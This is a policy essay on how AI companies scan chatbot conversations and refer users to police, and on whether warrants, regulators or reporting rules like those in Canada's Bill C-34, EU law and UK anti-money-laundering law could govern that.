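OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, who was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held him for 54 days. He was released in August with an electronic tag and orders to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

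The other link was to a television report about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The best-documented referral comes from the same county and may be the same case. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she would not take him back, shooting her and then himself.

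OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent the woman directly, according to *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. They found the same pattern in both, decided that the threat was credible and arrested him on 29 May. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

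This is good evidence that a referral can identify a dangerous man. Zhou had kept contacting the woman from temporary numbers after she tried to block him, and he had told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI prevented a murder. Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. 박 dates the messages to March. If that is right, Zhou's deadline for himself passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the chats, which it did about six days before the arrest.

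Anthropic has made at least one such report too. In September 2026, Florida police arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. She faces a second-degree felony charge, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. The account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case as of early October, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

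Even a conviction would not show whether she was dangerous, because the alleged offence is writing the threat. Typing a threat to a chatbot also may not always be a crime. Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats apply only if the threat reached another person, or another person could have seen it.

These examples cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because journalists find cases through arrests and court papers. A mistaken report usually leads to neither, as when officers visit a novelist, apologise and leave. OpenAI may not know its error rate either, since it would need the police to tell it what they found.

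Missed warnings are much easier to see. After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, it became public that OpenAI had banned the killer's account and told nobody. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that a low threshold for reporting would have companies share intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion, but with a high one they might fail to stop the next attack.

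If everyone blames a company for missing dangerous people and nobody notices when it reports harmless ones, it will probably report more and more people. OpenAI has already loosened its criteria for doing so. If the reviewers in the invented example had kept all 10 true flags by dismissing only 98% of the false ones, they would have found one more dangerous person and reported about 1,000 more harmless ones.

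OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. Rijo found no commitment to publish particular figures. The most useful data would be the number of flags and referrals, and what the police concluded about each referral.

### Scams and propaganda

Companies can also point to misuse they stopped without needing the police. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024, when it began publishing such cases, and the autumn of 2025. In February 2026 it described a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI thought the service was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and pressed the men to make large payments.

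Other cases mattered less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, which published an index flattering to Russia. The company conceded that the campaign seemed to have reached relatively small audiences.

The count of networks excludes those OpenAI missed, and it doesn't show how many of the scammers then opened accounts with another chatbot. But it is still real evidence in favour of scanning and human review. A mistaken ban also does less damage than a mistaken report to the police, not least because the user finds out about it.

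Some errors are even easier to correct. If OpenAI's software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can verify their age, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

### Do people hold back?

Most people do not seem to believe that their chats are private, but they use chatbots anyway. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it at least once a week. Their average answer on whether their chats would stay private was 40, where 50 was neutral. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots that people add to group chats. Many participants underestimated how much the bots could read, but even those who understood this well typically kept using the bots because they found them useful.

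People can keep using a chatbot but withhold information from it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults in 2024, about a third of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. Half of these regular users said they removed sensitive details from what they typed, and most said they did not share sensitive data at all. They may have been as concerned about hackers, or companies training on their chats, as about the police.

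Fear of the authorities is clearer in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Abortion is now a crime in some American states, and nine participants worried that the government could obtain their chats or that their questions would be flagged. Yet participants often trusted the chatbots and sometimes preferred them to doctors and nurses.

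These studies do not isolate the effect of monitoring, let alone of referrals to the police, partly because self-censorship often consists of doing nothing. *Silence and Noise* (2026), a study of American social media users, acknowledges that researchers cannot directly observe a decision not to post and so have to rely on what people say about themselves.

Older studies compared what people looked up online before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by a few per cent. Jonathon Penney studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. In 2016 he reported that visits had dropped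 by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how he measured it.

Those are still some of the best studies of the question, but they have limits as a guide to chatbots. People were reacting to major news about a government, and interest in terrorism rises and falls for other reasons. A reader who avoids an encyclopedia article also gives up less than someone who decides not to tell anybody that he is frightened of his own temper. Only OpenAI has the data to run the same comparison on ChatGPT, for example by checking whether users talked less about anger or jealousy after newspapers reported Zhou's arrest.

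People who need help are probably the most likely to be harmed by keeping quiet. Cheon and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which fear of being forced into treatment led some people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. OpenAI has said that it does not refer cases of self-harm to the police, but a user in distress is unlikely to know that. ChatGPT may also cut the user off. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

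OpenAI sometimes wants its monitoring to discourage people from speaking freely. It is better if a man planning a murder is too nervous to ask ChatGPT for advice, although the police then lose their chance of a warning. As more people learn about the monitoring, the careful ones will stop typing their plans or move to a model on their own computer. The people OpenAI still flagged would be impulsive, ill or writing fiction, and a larger share of its referrals would probably be false alarms.

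## Could warrants work where every conversation is scanned?

In Malone's time, the police had to tell the Home Secretary whose line they wanted to tap and why. OpenAI scans everyone's conversations because it does not know which users are dangerous. Nobody has a reason to name the man in Leeds on a warrant application until the software flags him, and by then it is too late to ask permission for the scanning.

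Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty when they search all the traffic on a cable for terrorists they have not yet identified. The European Court of Human Rights summarised a 2015 report by the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, as saying that mass collection lets agencies look for "hitherto unknown dangers rather than investigating known ones".

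Parliament could require a warrant at any of four points. The numbers below are rough guesses for OpenAI's worldwide service.

| Warrant needed before | Who applies, and on what grounds | Who decides, and how fast | Likely number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The company, because some kinds of misuse are serious enough to search for | A minister and a judge, over several weeks | Two a year |
| Human review | The company, because its software has flagged a conversation | A judge, within hours | Perhaps 100,000 a day |
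| Non-emergency referral | The company, because it believes a user is planning a serious crime | A duty judge, within a day or so | At most several hundred a year |
| Police access to more data | The police, because they suspect a particular person | A judge, within days, or hours if urgent | Several hundred a year |

### Before scanning

A warrant for scanning would have to be a bulk warrant, which names no suspect and authorises the collection of large numbers of communications for later searching. Britain already has several kinds. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R (Liberty) v Secretaries of State* (2023) lists separate ones in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 for interception and for acquiring communications data. Only the intelligence agencies can apply for a bulk interception warrant, and its main purpose must be to obtain the communications of people overseas. A Judicial Commissioner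 must approve the warrant, which lasts six months.

An AI company's version might work similarly. Every six months OpenAI would tell a minister and a judge what kinds of misuse its software looked for and why, and they would approve the list or remove items from it.

The European Court set out what a bulk system must contain in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, in May 2021. Campaigners and journalists had complained about British surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021), all 17 judges found that bulk interception under the 2000 Act had breached Article 8. They did not object to bulk interception as such. They also accepted that a requirement of "reasonable suspicion" suits the investigation of a known target better than a search meant to prevent unknown threats. In its place they required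 what they called "end-to-end safeguards":

1. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose. It need not be a court.
2. The authorisation must identify at least the categories of search terms that the agency will use.
3. Before the agency searches for an identifiable person, for example by email address, somebody else inside it must check the reasons.
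4. An independent authority must supervise every stage, from the first authorisation to the deletion of the material, and the agency must keep detailed records for it.
5. Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body that gives reasons and can order the agency to stop.

Britain had failed on the first three. The Secretary of State issued the warrants alone, and the applications did not list categories of search terms. Analysts recorded why they were searching for a particular person, and the Commissioner had praised the quality of these records, but nobody had to approve the searches beforehand. The Secretary of State's certificates were supposed to limit what analysts could examine, but they used phrases as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

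The second safeguard would be the most useful for chatbots. The British and Dutch governments had told the European Court of Human Rights that having to justify search terms in advance would seriously reduce the value of bulk interception. AI companies could object more strongly, because a classifier is not a list of words and engineers retrain it often. The Court noted the governments' objection and, as a compromise, asked only for categories of search terms. OpenAI could list threats to kill, child abuse and biological weapons without revealing how it detects them. A judge could ask why "illicit activity" was on the list and what it covered. At present, the company could start looking for tax evasion or illegal abortions next week without having to tell anyone outside.

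Requiring warrants would slow monitoring somewhat. If fraudsters invented a new scam, OpenAI would need a quick way to add it to the list of approved searches. Otherwise, the scam could spread until somebody approved the search. If a judge refused to renew the warrant, the company would have to stop looking for misuse of its own product.

Would state approval protect users, or make the scanning state surveillance? I would expect it to do some of each.

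Users would gain legal protection, because it would be much easier to argue that Article 8 applied to scanning that officials had approved. But officials would also have a say in what a company looks for in everybody's private conversations. A minister who renews the warrant twice a year could hint that the next list of categories ought to include people organising illegal protests, and a company that needed the renewal would find it awkward to refuse. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting the minister and judge remove categories but never add them, and by having the warrant permit scanning rather than order it.

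The European Court of Human Rights might also reject the warrant. The Court accepted bulk interception as a way to protect national security and other essential interests against serious external threats, and noted that states mostly aim it at international communications. The state would find it harder to justify OpenAI's scanning, which looks for ordinary crimes in the chats of people in the UK.

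The idea would probably not get that far in America. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that a valid search warrant must particularly describe the thing to be searched, and that bulk orders often fail this test. Lawyers there are already arguing about "reverse" warrants, which make a company search all its users' records to find those who did a particular thing. Stanford CIS (2026) treats a federal warrant served on OpenAI as a reverse warrant because the investigators did not know the suspect's identity. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) calls AI records "natural targets" for more reverse warrants.

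Best Lawyers expects a demand to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain subject to conflict with the ban on general warrants. In 2024, a federal appeals court applied that ban to warrants for the location data of every phone near a crime. A warrant to scan all conversations for all kinds of misuse would be even broader.

### Before human review

In *Big Brother Watch* the Court thought safeguards mattered most at the end of the process, when an analyst examines a particular person's communications. That suggests requiring a judge's approval before the company's reviewer reads a conversation the software has flagged. British law has a similar requirement for intelligence agencies. Their analysts need a separate "targeted examination warrant" to pick out from bulk material the content of a person's messages if that person is known to be in the British Islands.

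The analyst, however, already knows whose messages he wants and can explain why, while OpenAI has only a flag from its classifier. A judge who saw just the classifier's score would have almost nothing to decide on. If he read the chat as well, the first person to read it would be someone who works for the state, and the man in Leeds might well prefer that the contractor read it instead.

Judges would also have too many flags to review. The hypothetical filter in the previous section flagged about 100,000 of every 100 million conversations. People were sending ChatGPT around 2.5 billion messages a day by the middle of 2025, so 100 million conversations a day is plausible. If a judge spent ten minutes on each flag, a day's flags would take nearly 16,700 hours, or more than 2,000 judges working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest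 Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of OpenAI reviewers who already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they have to read.

Users would also lose a protection, because human reviewers catch most of the software's mistakes. A company that had to wait for a judge's approval before a person could look at a chat might let the software close accounts by itself.

A narrower rule would let reviewers read the flagged conversation freely but require approval before they open the user's other chats. That would greatly reduce the number of applications. It would sometimes hurt the user, because the other chats may contain context that explains the flagged one, such as the first eleven chapters of a novel. For searches aimed at one person, the Court asked only for a check by someone else in the agency, so approval by a second employee would be a closer equivalent than approval by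 a judge.

### Before a non-emergency referral

The number of referrals is manageable. The quarterly figure Rijo reported for OpenAI's referrals over possible violence works out at just over 800 a year worldwide. In Malone's time, the Home Secretary issued around 400 telephone warrants a year for England and Wales alone. A few judges could handle OpenAI's British cases alongside their other work.

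Parliament would have to exempt child abuse from any warrant requirement. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day in the first half of 2026, and a rule that made companies wait for a judge would conflict with the British duty to report.

The time limits matter more than the numbers. Suppose the man in Leeds writes at 9.40 on a Friday night that he has bought a knife and that his former colleague will be alone at home the next evening. The software flags the message within seconds. A reviewer reads it at 10.30, and by 11.15 an investigator thinks the man probably means it.

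With an emergency exception, OpenAI would ring the FBI at once, and West Yorkshire Police could be at the man's door before morning. The company would explain its decision to a judge afterwards. If Parliament copied the 2016 Act's time limit for urgent interception warrants, the judge would have until the end of Wednesday to decide whether there had been an emergency. If there had not, he could order the police to delete the chats and tell the man what had happened, but officers would already have been to the man's house.

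No sensible legislature would pass a version without an exception. If the court opens at ten on Monday, OpenAI would have to wait almost 59 hours, including the evening the colleague spends alone. A duty judge would shorten the wait, but the company would still have to find a British lawyer, write a statement and wake the judge, and three or four hours would be quick.

Suppose he had written only that she would be sorry one of these days, and then asked what time her office closed. This is probably not an emergency, so OpenAI would apply for a warrant on Monday morning and get an answer that afternoon. The judge might usefully ask whether anyone had checked if the man was writing fiction.

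But the investigator has to choose between the two procedures on Friday night. A judge will reprimand her on Wednesday if she wrongly calls it an emergency, but somebody may be dead by then if she wrongly waits. Like most people in her position, she will call nearly everything an emergency. Parliament could make companies publish how often they used the exception and how often judges disagreed, but that would only partly offset the pressure to use it.

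If OpenAI follows its own test of imminent risk, almost all its referrals are already emergencies, and the warrant requirement would rarely apply to it. The requirement would have more effect on a company with a looser policy, such as Anthropic.

Some delay would do no harm. 爱范儿 reported that the sheriff's office arrested Darren Zhou about six days after receiving his chats, so taking a day to go before a judge would have made little difference in his case, although nobody could have known that at the time.

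### Before the police seek more

Once OpenAI has reported a user, the police have a name and a reason to suspect him, so an ordinary warrant can work. American police already need one to get the rest of his chats. Stanford CIS cites a case in which the FBI obtained a warrant for a known suspect's prompts to Grok as a further sign that federal policy is to get a warrant for such data. British police can ask a judge for an order under the agreement with the United States.

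Under British law, the police need nobody's permission to read a year of chats that the company has already sent. Parliament could close this gap by letting officers read the conversation that led to the report and requiring a judge's approval for the rest, unless they needed to read it urgently, for example to locate the man.

In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court found a breach of freedom of expression partly because analysts who came across a journalist's confidential material by accident could go on storing and reading it. It said that a judge or another independent body should have to authorise this. The Court was protecting journalists' sources and did not set the same rule for everybody. But requiring authorisation once reviewers know what they have found would also work well for the other eleven months of a chatbot user's conversations.

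The Court was less demanding about material that British agencies received from foreign ones. By 12 votes to 5, it held that clear rules, supervision and later review were enough. Four of the dissenting judges thought the full end-to-end safeguards should apply even when the authorities had not intercepted the material themselves. If their view had prevailed, it would have been easier to argue that the police need independent approval to use what OpenAI sends them. But a foreign intelligence agency is a rather different source from a company, and the majority's ruling does not settle whether the police need that approval.

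This warrant would slow the police somewhat, and they might miss something in the older chats that they did not know to ask for. It could also help the suspect, because a judge who ordered the company to produce more could require it to include ChatGPT's replies, which were missing in the Brazilian farmer's case, according to his lawyer. The replies might show whether the chatbot had encouraged a user or whether the user was writing a story with it.

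### The case for asking first

The best argument for warrants is that the company has its own interests. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) says that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports this year about threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats were in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police information identifying the users, even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Anthropic has as much right as anyone to report a threat, but it was both the alleged victim and the one deciding whose identity to reveal. An independent judge might have asked why the police needed the users' identities in the doubtful cases.

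Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for such referrals. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, warns more broadly that a company can disclose chats "in their sole discretion", and that users cannot claim the privacy they might expect.

A warrant is also needed before any damage is done, whereas a regulator can fine a company for a bad referral only after the police have read about the man's drinking and his neighbours have seen the patrol car. In a separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights case *Big Brother Watch*, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque argued that judges should authorise, supervise and review bulk interception because it is so intrusive. He saw no reason why a state governed by the rule of law should not trust its senior judges with the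 task, and he thought the majority's standards "very lax".

An application would also leave a record, so a defendant could find out what the company had told the judge and what it had left out. This would work only if Parliament did not copy the law on interception warrants, which generally keeps them out of court. The public now depends on lawsuits for such information. Lee reports that a federal judge in California refused to let OpenAI keep the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats secret, and that the court was due to unseal them on 8 December, ten months after the killings.

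Lawyers and campaigners who want warrants for AI chats are mostly concerned with police demands. EFF says that the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant before the government can compel a company to hand over private communications, and it wants AI companies to resist bulk orders. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel at a 2026 privacy conference where speakers took the same view, arguing that existing precedents protect chats and that users should not lose this protection because a company holds the data. These are good reasons to require a warrant when the police demand chats from OpenAI, but they apply much less when OpenAI reports a user to the police on its own initiative.

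### The case against

The obvious objection to requiring a warrant is delay, and people who have dealt with a missed warning feel it most strongly. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the people of Tumbler Ridge he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The Canadian ministers who summoned his company wanted it to report more people, sooner. Neither Altman nor the ministers were discussing warrants, but needing a judge's approval adds a step that can delay or prevent a warning to police. An emergency exception would answer most of this objection, but it would leave few cases that needed a warrant.

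Judges might also approve everything. The American court that authorises national security surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure understates the court's scrutiny, because officials drop or rewrite weak applications before a judge can refuse them. The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that about 24% of the matters before it in three months of 2013 changed substantially because of its questions.

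Judges would find referrals harder to refuse. A judge would hear only from the company, at short notice, about a user who might kill somebody. The public would probably never learn of a needless referral he approved, but newspapers would name him if he refused a necessary one. Parliament could improve the hearing by providing a lawyer to argue for the absent user, as it has for some national security cases, but the hearing would then take longer.

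A British warrant requirement may also be hard to enforce against a foreign company. OpenAI's reviewer may be in California, and so may the FBI agent she calls. Parliament could have the company fined for making that call without a British judge's permission, but it is hard to imagine a regulator punishing anyone for warning the FBI about a murder in Leeds. Parliament would not have this problem with West Yorkshire Police, whose officers must obey British law wherever the chats came from.

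The last objection is that a warrant requirement might lead companies to scan less. American law does not require them to search for planned violence, and a company that finds a threat has to deal with it. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more litigation over what a responsibility to report to the police would involve, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026). If every worrying chat also required lawyers and a court application, a small company might choose not to look for threats.

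OpenAI would probably go on scanning, because it does not want its product associated with murders. It might even welcome having a judge decide, because it could send him every doubtful case and say afterwards that the decision was his. The few hundred applications a year would then become thousands. A warrant requirement that applied only to the police would give companies no reason to stop scanning or to send every doubtful case to a judge, since they could report a threat without a warrant and leave the police to apply for the rest.

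## What have legislators done instead of requiring warrants?

Legislators have mostly kept judges out of companies' decisions to scan and report. Instead, they have set rules on what companies may look for, or on when they must tell the authorities, and left a regulator to check that companies comply. The table compares a Canadian bill on chatbots and social media, two European Union laws on online services, and the British rules that make banks report suspected money laundering.

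| Law | Must the company monitor? | What leads to a report? | Who receives it? | Who checks the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet in force) | Only enough to recognise a user in crisis | The company's own criteria, alongside official guidelines | The police | A new Digital Safety Commission |
| EU exemption for child-abuse scanning (2021 to April 2026) | No, but it may | Abuse images or grooming | The police, or a body such as NCMEC | Data protection authorities |
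| EU Digital Services Act | No | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | The police or judicial authorities | National regulators and the European Commission |
| British money-laundering rules | Yes | Suspicion of money laundering | The National Crime Agency | The Financial Conduct Authority and other supervisors |

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced its Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026, four months after the killings in Tumbler Ridge. Most of the public debate has been about banning under-16s from social media, but the bill also covers chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user, if they have more users than a threshold the cabinet would set. The bill would almost certainly cover ChatGPT.

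If a user in Calgary told ChatGPT that he was going to kill a former colleague, section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require the chatbot to break off immediately and direct him to a crisis service where he could talk to a person right then. The same would apply if he spoke of suicide or self-harm. The duty depends on the user expressing an intention, so it might not cover someone like the man in Leeds, who said he hated his colleague and then asked about her routine.

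In practice, section 51 requires some scanning, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a conversation without recognising what the user has said. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for "harmful content", but that term covers seven listed categories, and a user's suicidal thoughts are not obviously in any of them. Section 51 does not require human review, because the chatbot could respond without any employee seeing the chat.

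Reports to the police would stay voluntary. The Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, what it should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of somebody killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, because a company would only need to suspect a risk, and the danger would not have to be imminent. Before issuing the guidelines, the Commission would have to consult the police and the Privacy Commissioner. If it rejected the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, it would have to explain why to him.

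Section 58 would require each company to give the Commission a digital safety plan that included its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding whether to alert the police. The plan would also have to give the number of alerts, the forces that received them and the circumstances of each alert. A company with no criteria could say so and still comply, though few would want to publish that after Tumbler Ridge.

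The public would see less than the Commission. Companies would have to omit from the published plan the circumstances of each alert and anything about an alert that might prejudice an investigation. They could also omit trade secrets and confidential technical information, and OpenAI might argue that this covers its "structured criteria" for rating risk. Even so, Canadians would probably learn how many people each company reported, a figure OpenAI has so far disclosed for only one quarter.

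They would not necessarily learn how many of those reports were mistaken, because the bill does not require companies to count false alarms or dismissed flags. The Commission could add these counts to the plan by regulation. The bill also does not require a company to tell a user that it has reported him. Canada's existing federal privacy law does require a company that discloses someone's information because of an emergency threatening life to tell that person in writing without delay. But the same law lets a company report a suspected crime to the authorities on its own initiative without telling the suspect, so a company could often rely on that provision instead.

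The Commission's inspectors could demand any document they considered necessary to check compliance. They would not need a warrant for this, but they would need one, or the occupier's consent, to enter premises, including by logging in to a company's systems remotely. The Commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It could not fine a company merely for failing to call the police, because the guidelines would not be binding.

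That may change, because within three years of the review provision taking effect, the minister would have to begin a review of the Act and recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. The Commission might be able to make it compulsory sooner. Under section 52 it could make regulations on how companies must deal with a user who expresses an intention to kill, and that seems wide enough to include requiring them to call the police. The bill requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before making certain regulations, but not these. A court might well conclude that the Commission lacks this power, because Parliament would not have asked for a recommendation on compulsory reporting if the Commission could already impose it. The committee would do better to settle the point now.

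The bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December 2026. One day of testimony remained and amendments were due in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in roughly its present form. A Conservative MP quoted in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) put the government's estimate for setting up the regulator at 12 to 18 months or more, so the first safety plans may not appear until 2028.

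### The bill's critics

Canada's justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill affects the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government tabled on 19 October, lists section 8 of the Charter among the rights the bill engages. Section 8 protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the state. A law that authorises a state search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than is reasonably necessary.

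A Charter statement is not a legal opinion. Geist (2026) points out in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of this one repeats the statement for an earlier bill. Section 8 most clearly applies to the inspectors, who work for the state and could demand documents that contain people's chats. It is harder to apply to a company that decides for itself to call the police, for much the same reasons as Article 8 in Europe.

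Canadian courts restrict what the police may do with material they receive. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the police had needed a warrant to search a teacher's work laptop, on which a school technician had found nude photographs of a pupil. The school board owned the laptop and had given it to the police, but the court held that the board could not give up the teacher's privacy on his behalf. OpenAI could distinguish its case by saying that the user wrote to it, but the ruling would still give a Canadian user a decent argument against the police reading a year of his chats without a warrant.

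Luke Neilson, vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times that the bill's vague duties and large fines will lead chatbot companies to monitor more and, to be safe, send far more chats to the police, including more "false positives". The police could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

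Section 51 would require the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, which the user could ignore. Part of his argument misreads it as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the police. The police can also already receive chats that a company volunteers, so the bill would not give them a new way to obtain conversations.

His point about incentives is better. An OpenAI investigator who is unsure about a case would know that the official guidelines set a low threshold for reporting, and that a victim's lawyer would quote them if she didn't report and turned out to be wrong. No guideline would protect the user in the same way. The committee could fix some of this by requiring the guidelines to cover when a company should *not* report and how little of a chat it should send.

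Others objected to compulsory reporting before there was a bill. On 24 February, two weeks after the killings, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University sent ministers a memo by Owen and Hayes (2026), *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. They argued that making companies report flagged conversations would require surveillance on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections". They also said it would rely entirely on a last resort, when a company might have prevented the danger earlier by designing its product differently. They wanted a regulator to see companies' risk assessments and their thresholds for calling the police.

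Owen and Hayes did not dismiss OpenAI's worry that reporting too many people could harm them, for instance if officers turned up unannounced at a teenager's door, but they objected to the company weighing that risk alone. The government largely took their advice. The bill puts design and disclosure first and leaves compulsory reporting for later. But better design might not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge killer, who opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. A call to the police might have stopped her, though nobody can know.

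### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

European legislators had to deal with existing scanning that they had made illegal more or less by accident. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids monitoring communications without the users' consent unless a law specifically allows it. At first it applied to telephone companies and similar providers, but not to most webmail and messaging apps. On 21 December 2020 a new telecommunications code widened the definition of a communications service, and the ban covered them too.

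Companies had for years compared the pictures in people's messages with known images of child abuse. The directive did not clearly allow this. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for abuse, and NCMEC's reports about the EU fell by more than half over the next few months, though the abuse itself had presumably not halved.

In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption. It let companies go on scanning messages for child abuse but did not oblige them to, and it came with conditions:

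- The company had to use the least intrusive technology available, and only to find, report and remove child abuse.
- It generally had to assess the risks and consult a data protection authority first.
- A person had to confirm suspected grooming, or images that nobody had previously identified, before the company reported them.
- Users had to have a way to complain.
- The company had to publish yearly figures, including its error rates.

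OpenAI does not meet the last condition for its reports of planned violence. The condition also worked less well than legislators had hoped. The European Commission had to judge from the companies' figures whether the scanning was proportionate, and concluded in 2023 that the data was insufficient for a definitive answer. Companies had counted different things in different ways. A legislature that wants useful figures must specify exactly what a company has to count, including what the police concluded about each report.

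The exemption was supposed to last only until the EU agreed on a permanent law. In 2022 the Commission proposed that a court or an independent authority could order a company to scan for child abuse. Though they resembled warrants, these orders would have compelled companies to search everyone on a service instead of stopping them from doing so. After years of argument, especially about encrypted messages, national governments dropped compulsory scanning from their agreed position in November 2025.

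Legislators extended the exemption once, but it expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and national governments could not agree on another extension. The Parliament wanted to limit scanning to users whom a judicial authority had linked to abuse, which would have come close to requiring a warrant. The governments wanted scanning to continue much as before. Companies that kept scanning private messages after the expiry were back in the legal position that had worried them in 2020.

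This probably made little difference to ChatGPT, because the exemption was for services that carry messages between people, not for conversations with a chatbot. But it shows a risk of temporary laws. The exemption lapsed in April because the two sides still disagreed, and neither had to persuade anybody that this outcome was sensible.

The EU's Digital Services Act may matter more to OpenAI. It requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to promptly tell the authorities if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those that have happened, and the danger need not be imminent. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores people's chats, the Act would have required OpenAI to report the man in Leeds had he lived in France. The Act also bars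 governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

### What banks report

Britain has made banks report suspicious customers for decades, so there is good evidence of how a compulsory system develops. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who suspects that a customer is laundering money must tell the bank's reporting officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. Either can go to prison for up to five years for failing to report. Banks must also monitor their customers' transactions, so they cannot avoid the duty to report by choosing not to look for suspicious activity.

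The threshold for suspicion is low. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. The agency received about 870,000 reports in the year to March 2024, mostly from banks. That is nearly 2,400 a day from one country, while OpenAI made two or three referrals a day worldwide for planned violence in the third quarter of 2026.

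In 2019 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, found that large numbers of poor-quality reports were burdening banks and investigators. Staff were unsure what counted as suspicion, and they reported defensively because they could be prosecuted for not reporting. A year earlier, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, had concluded that the unit receiving the reports needed far more resources.

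The penalties all push banks towards reporting their customers. In 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to monitor a gold dealer properly. Couriers had carried cash into branches, some of it in bin bags. A bank faces no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

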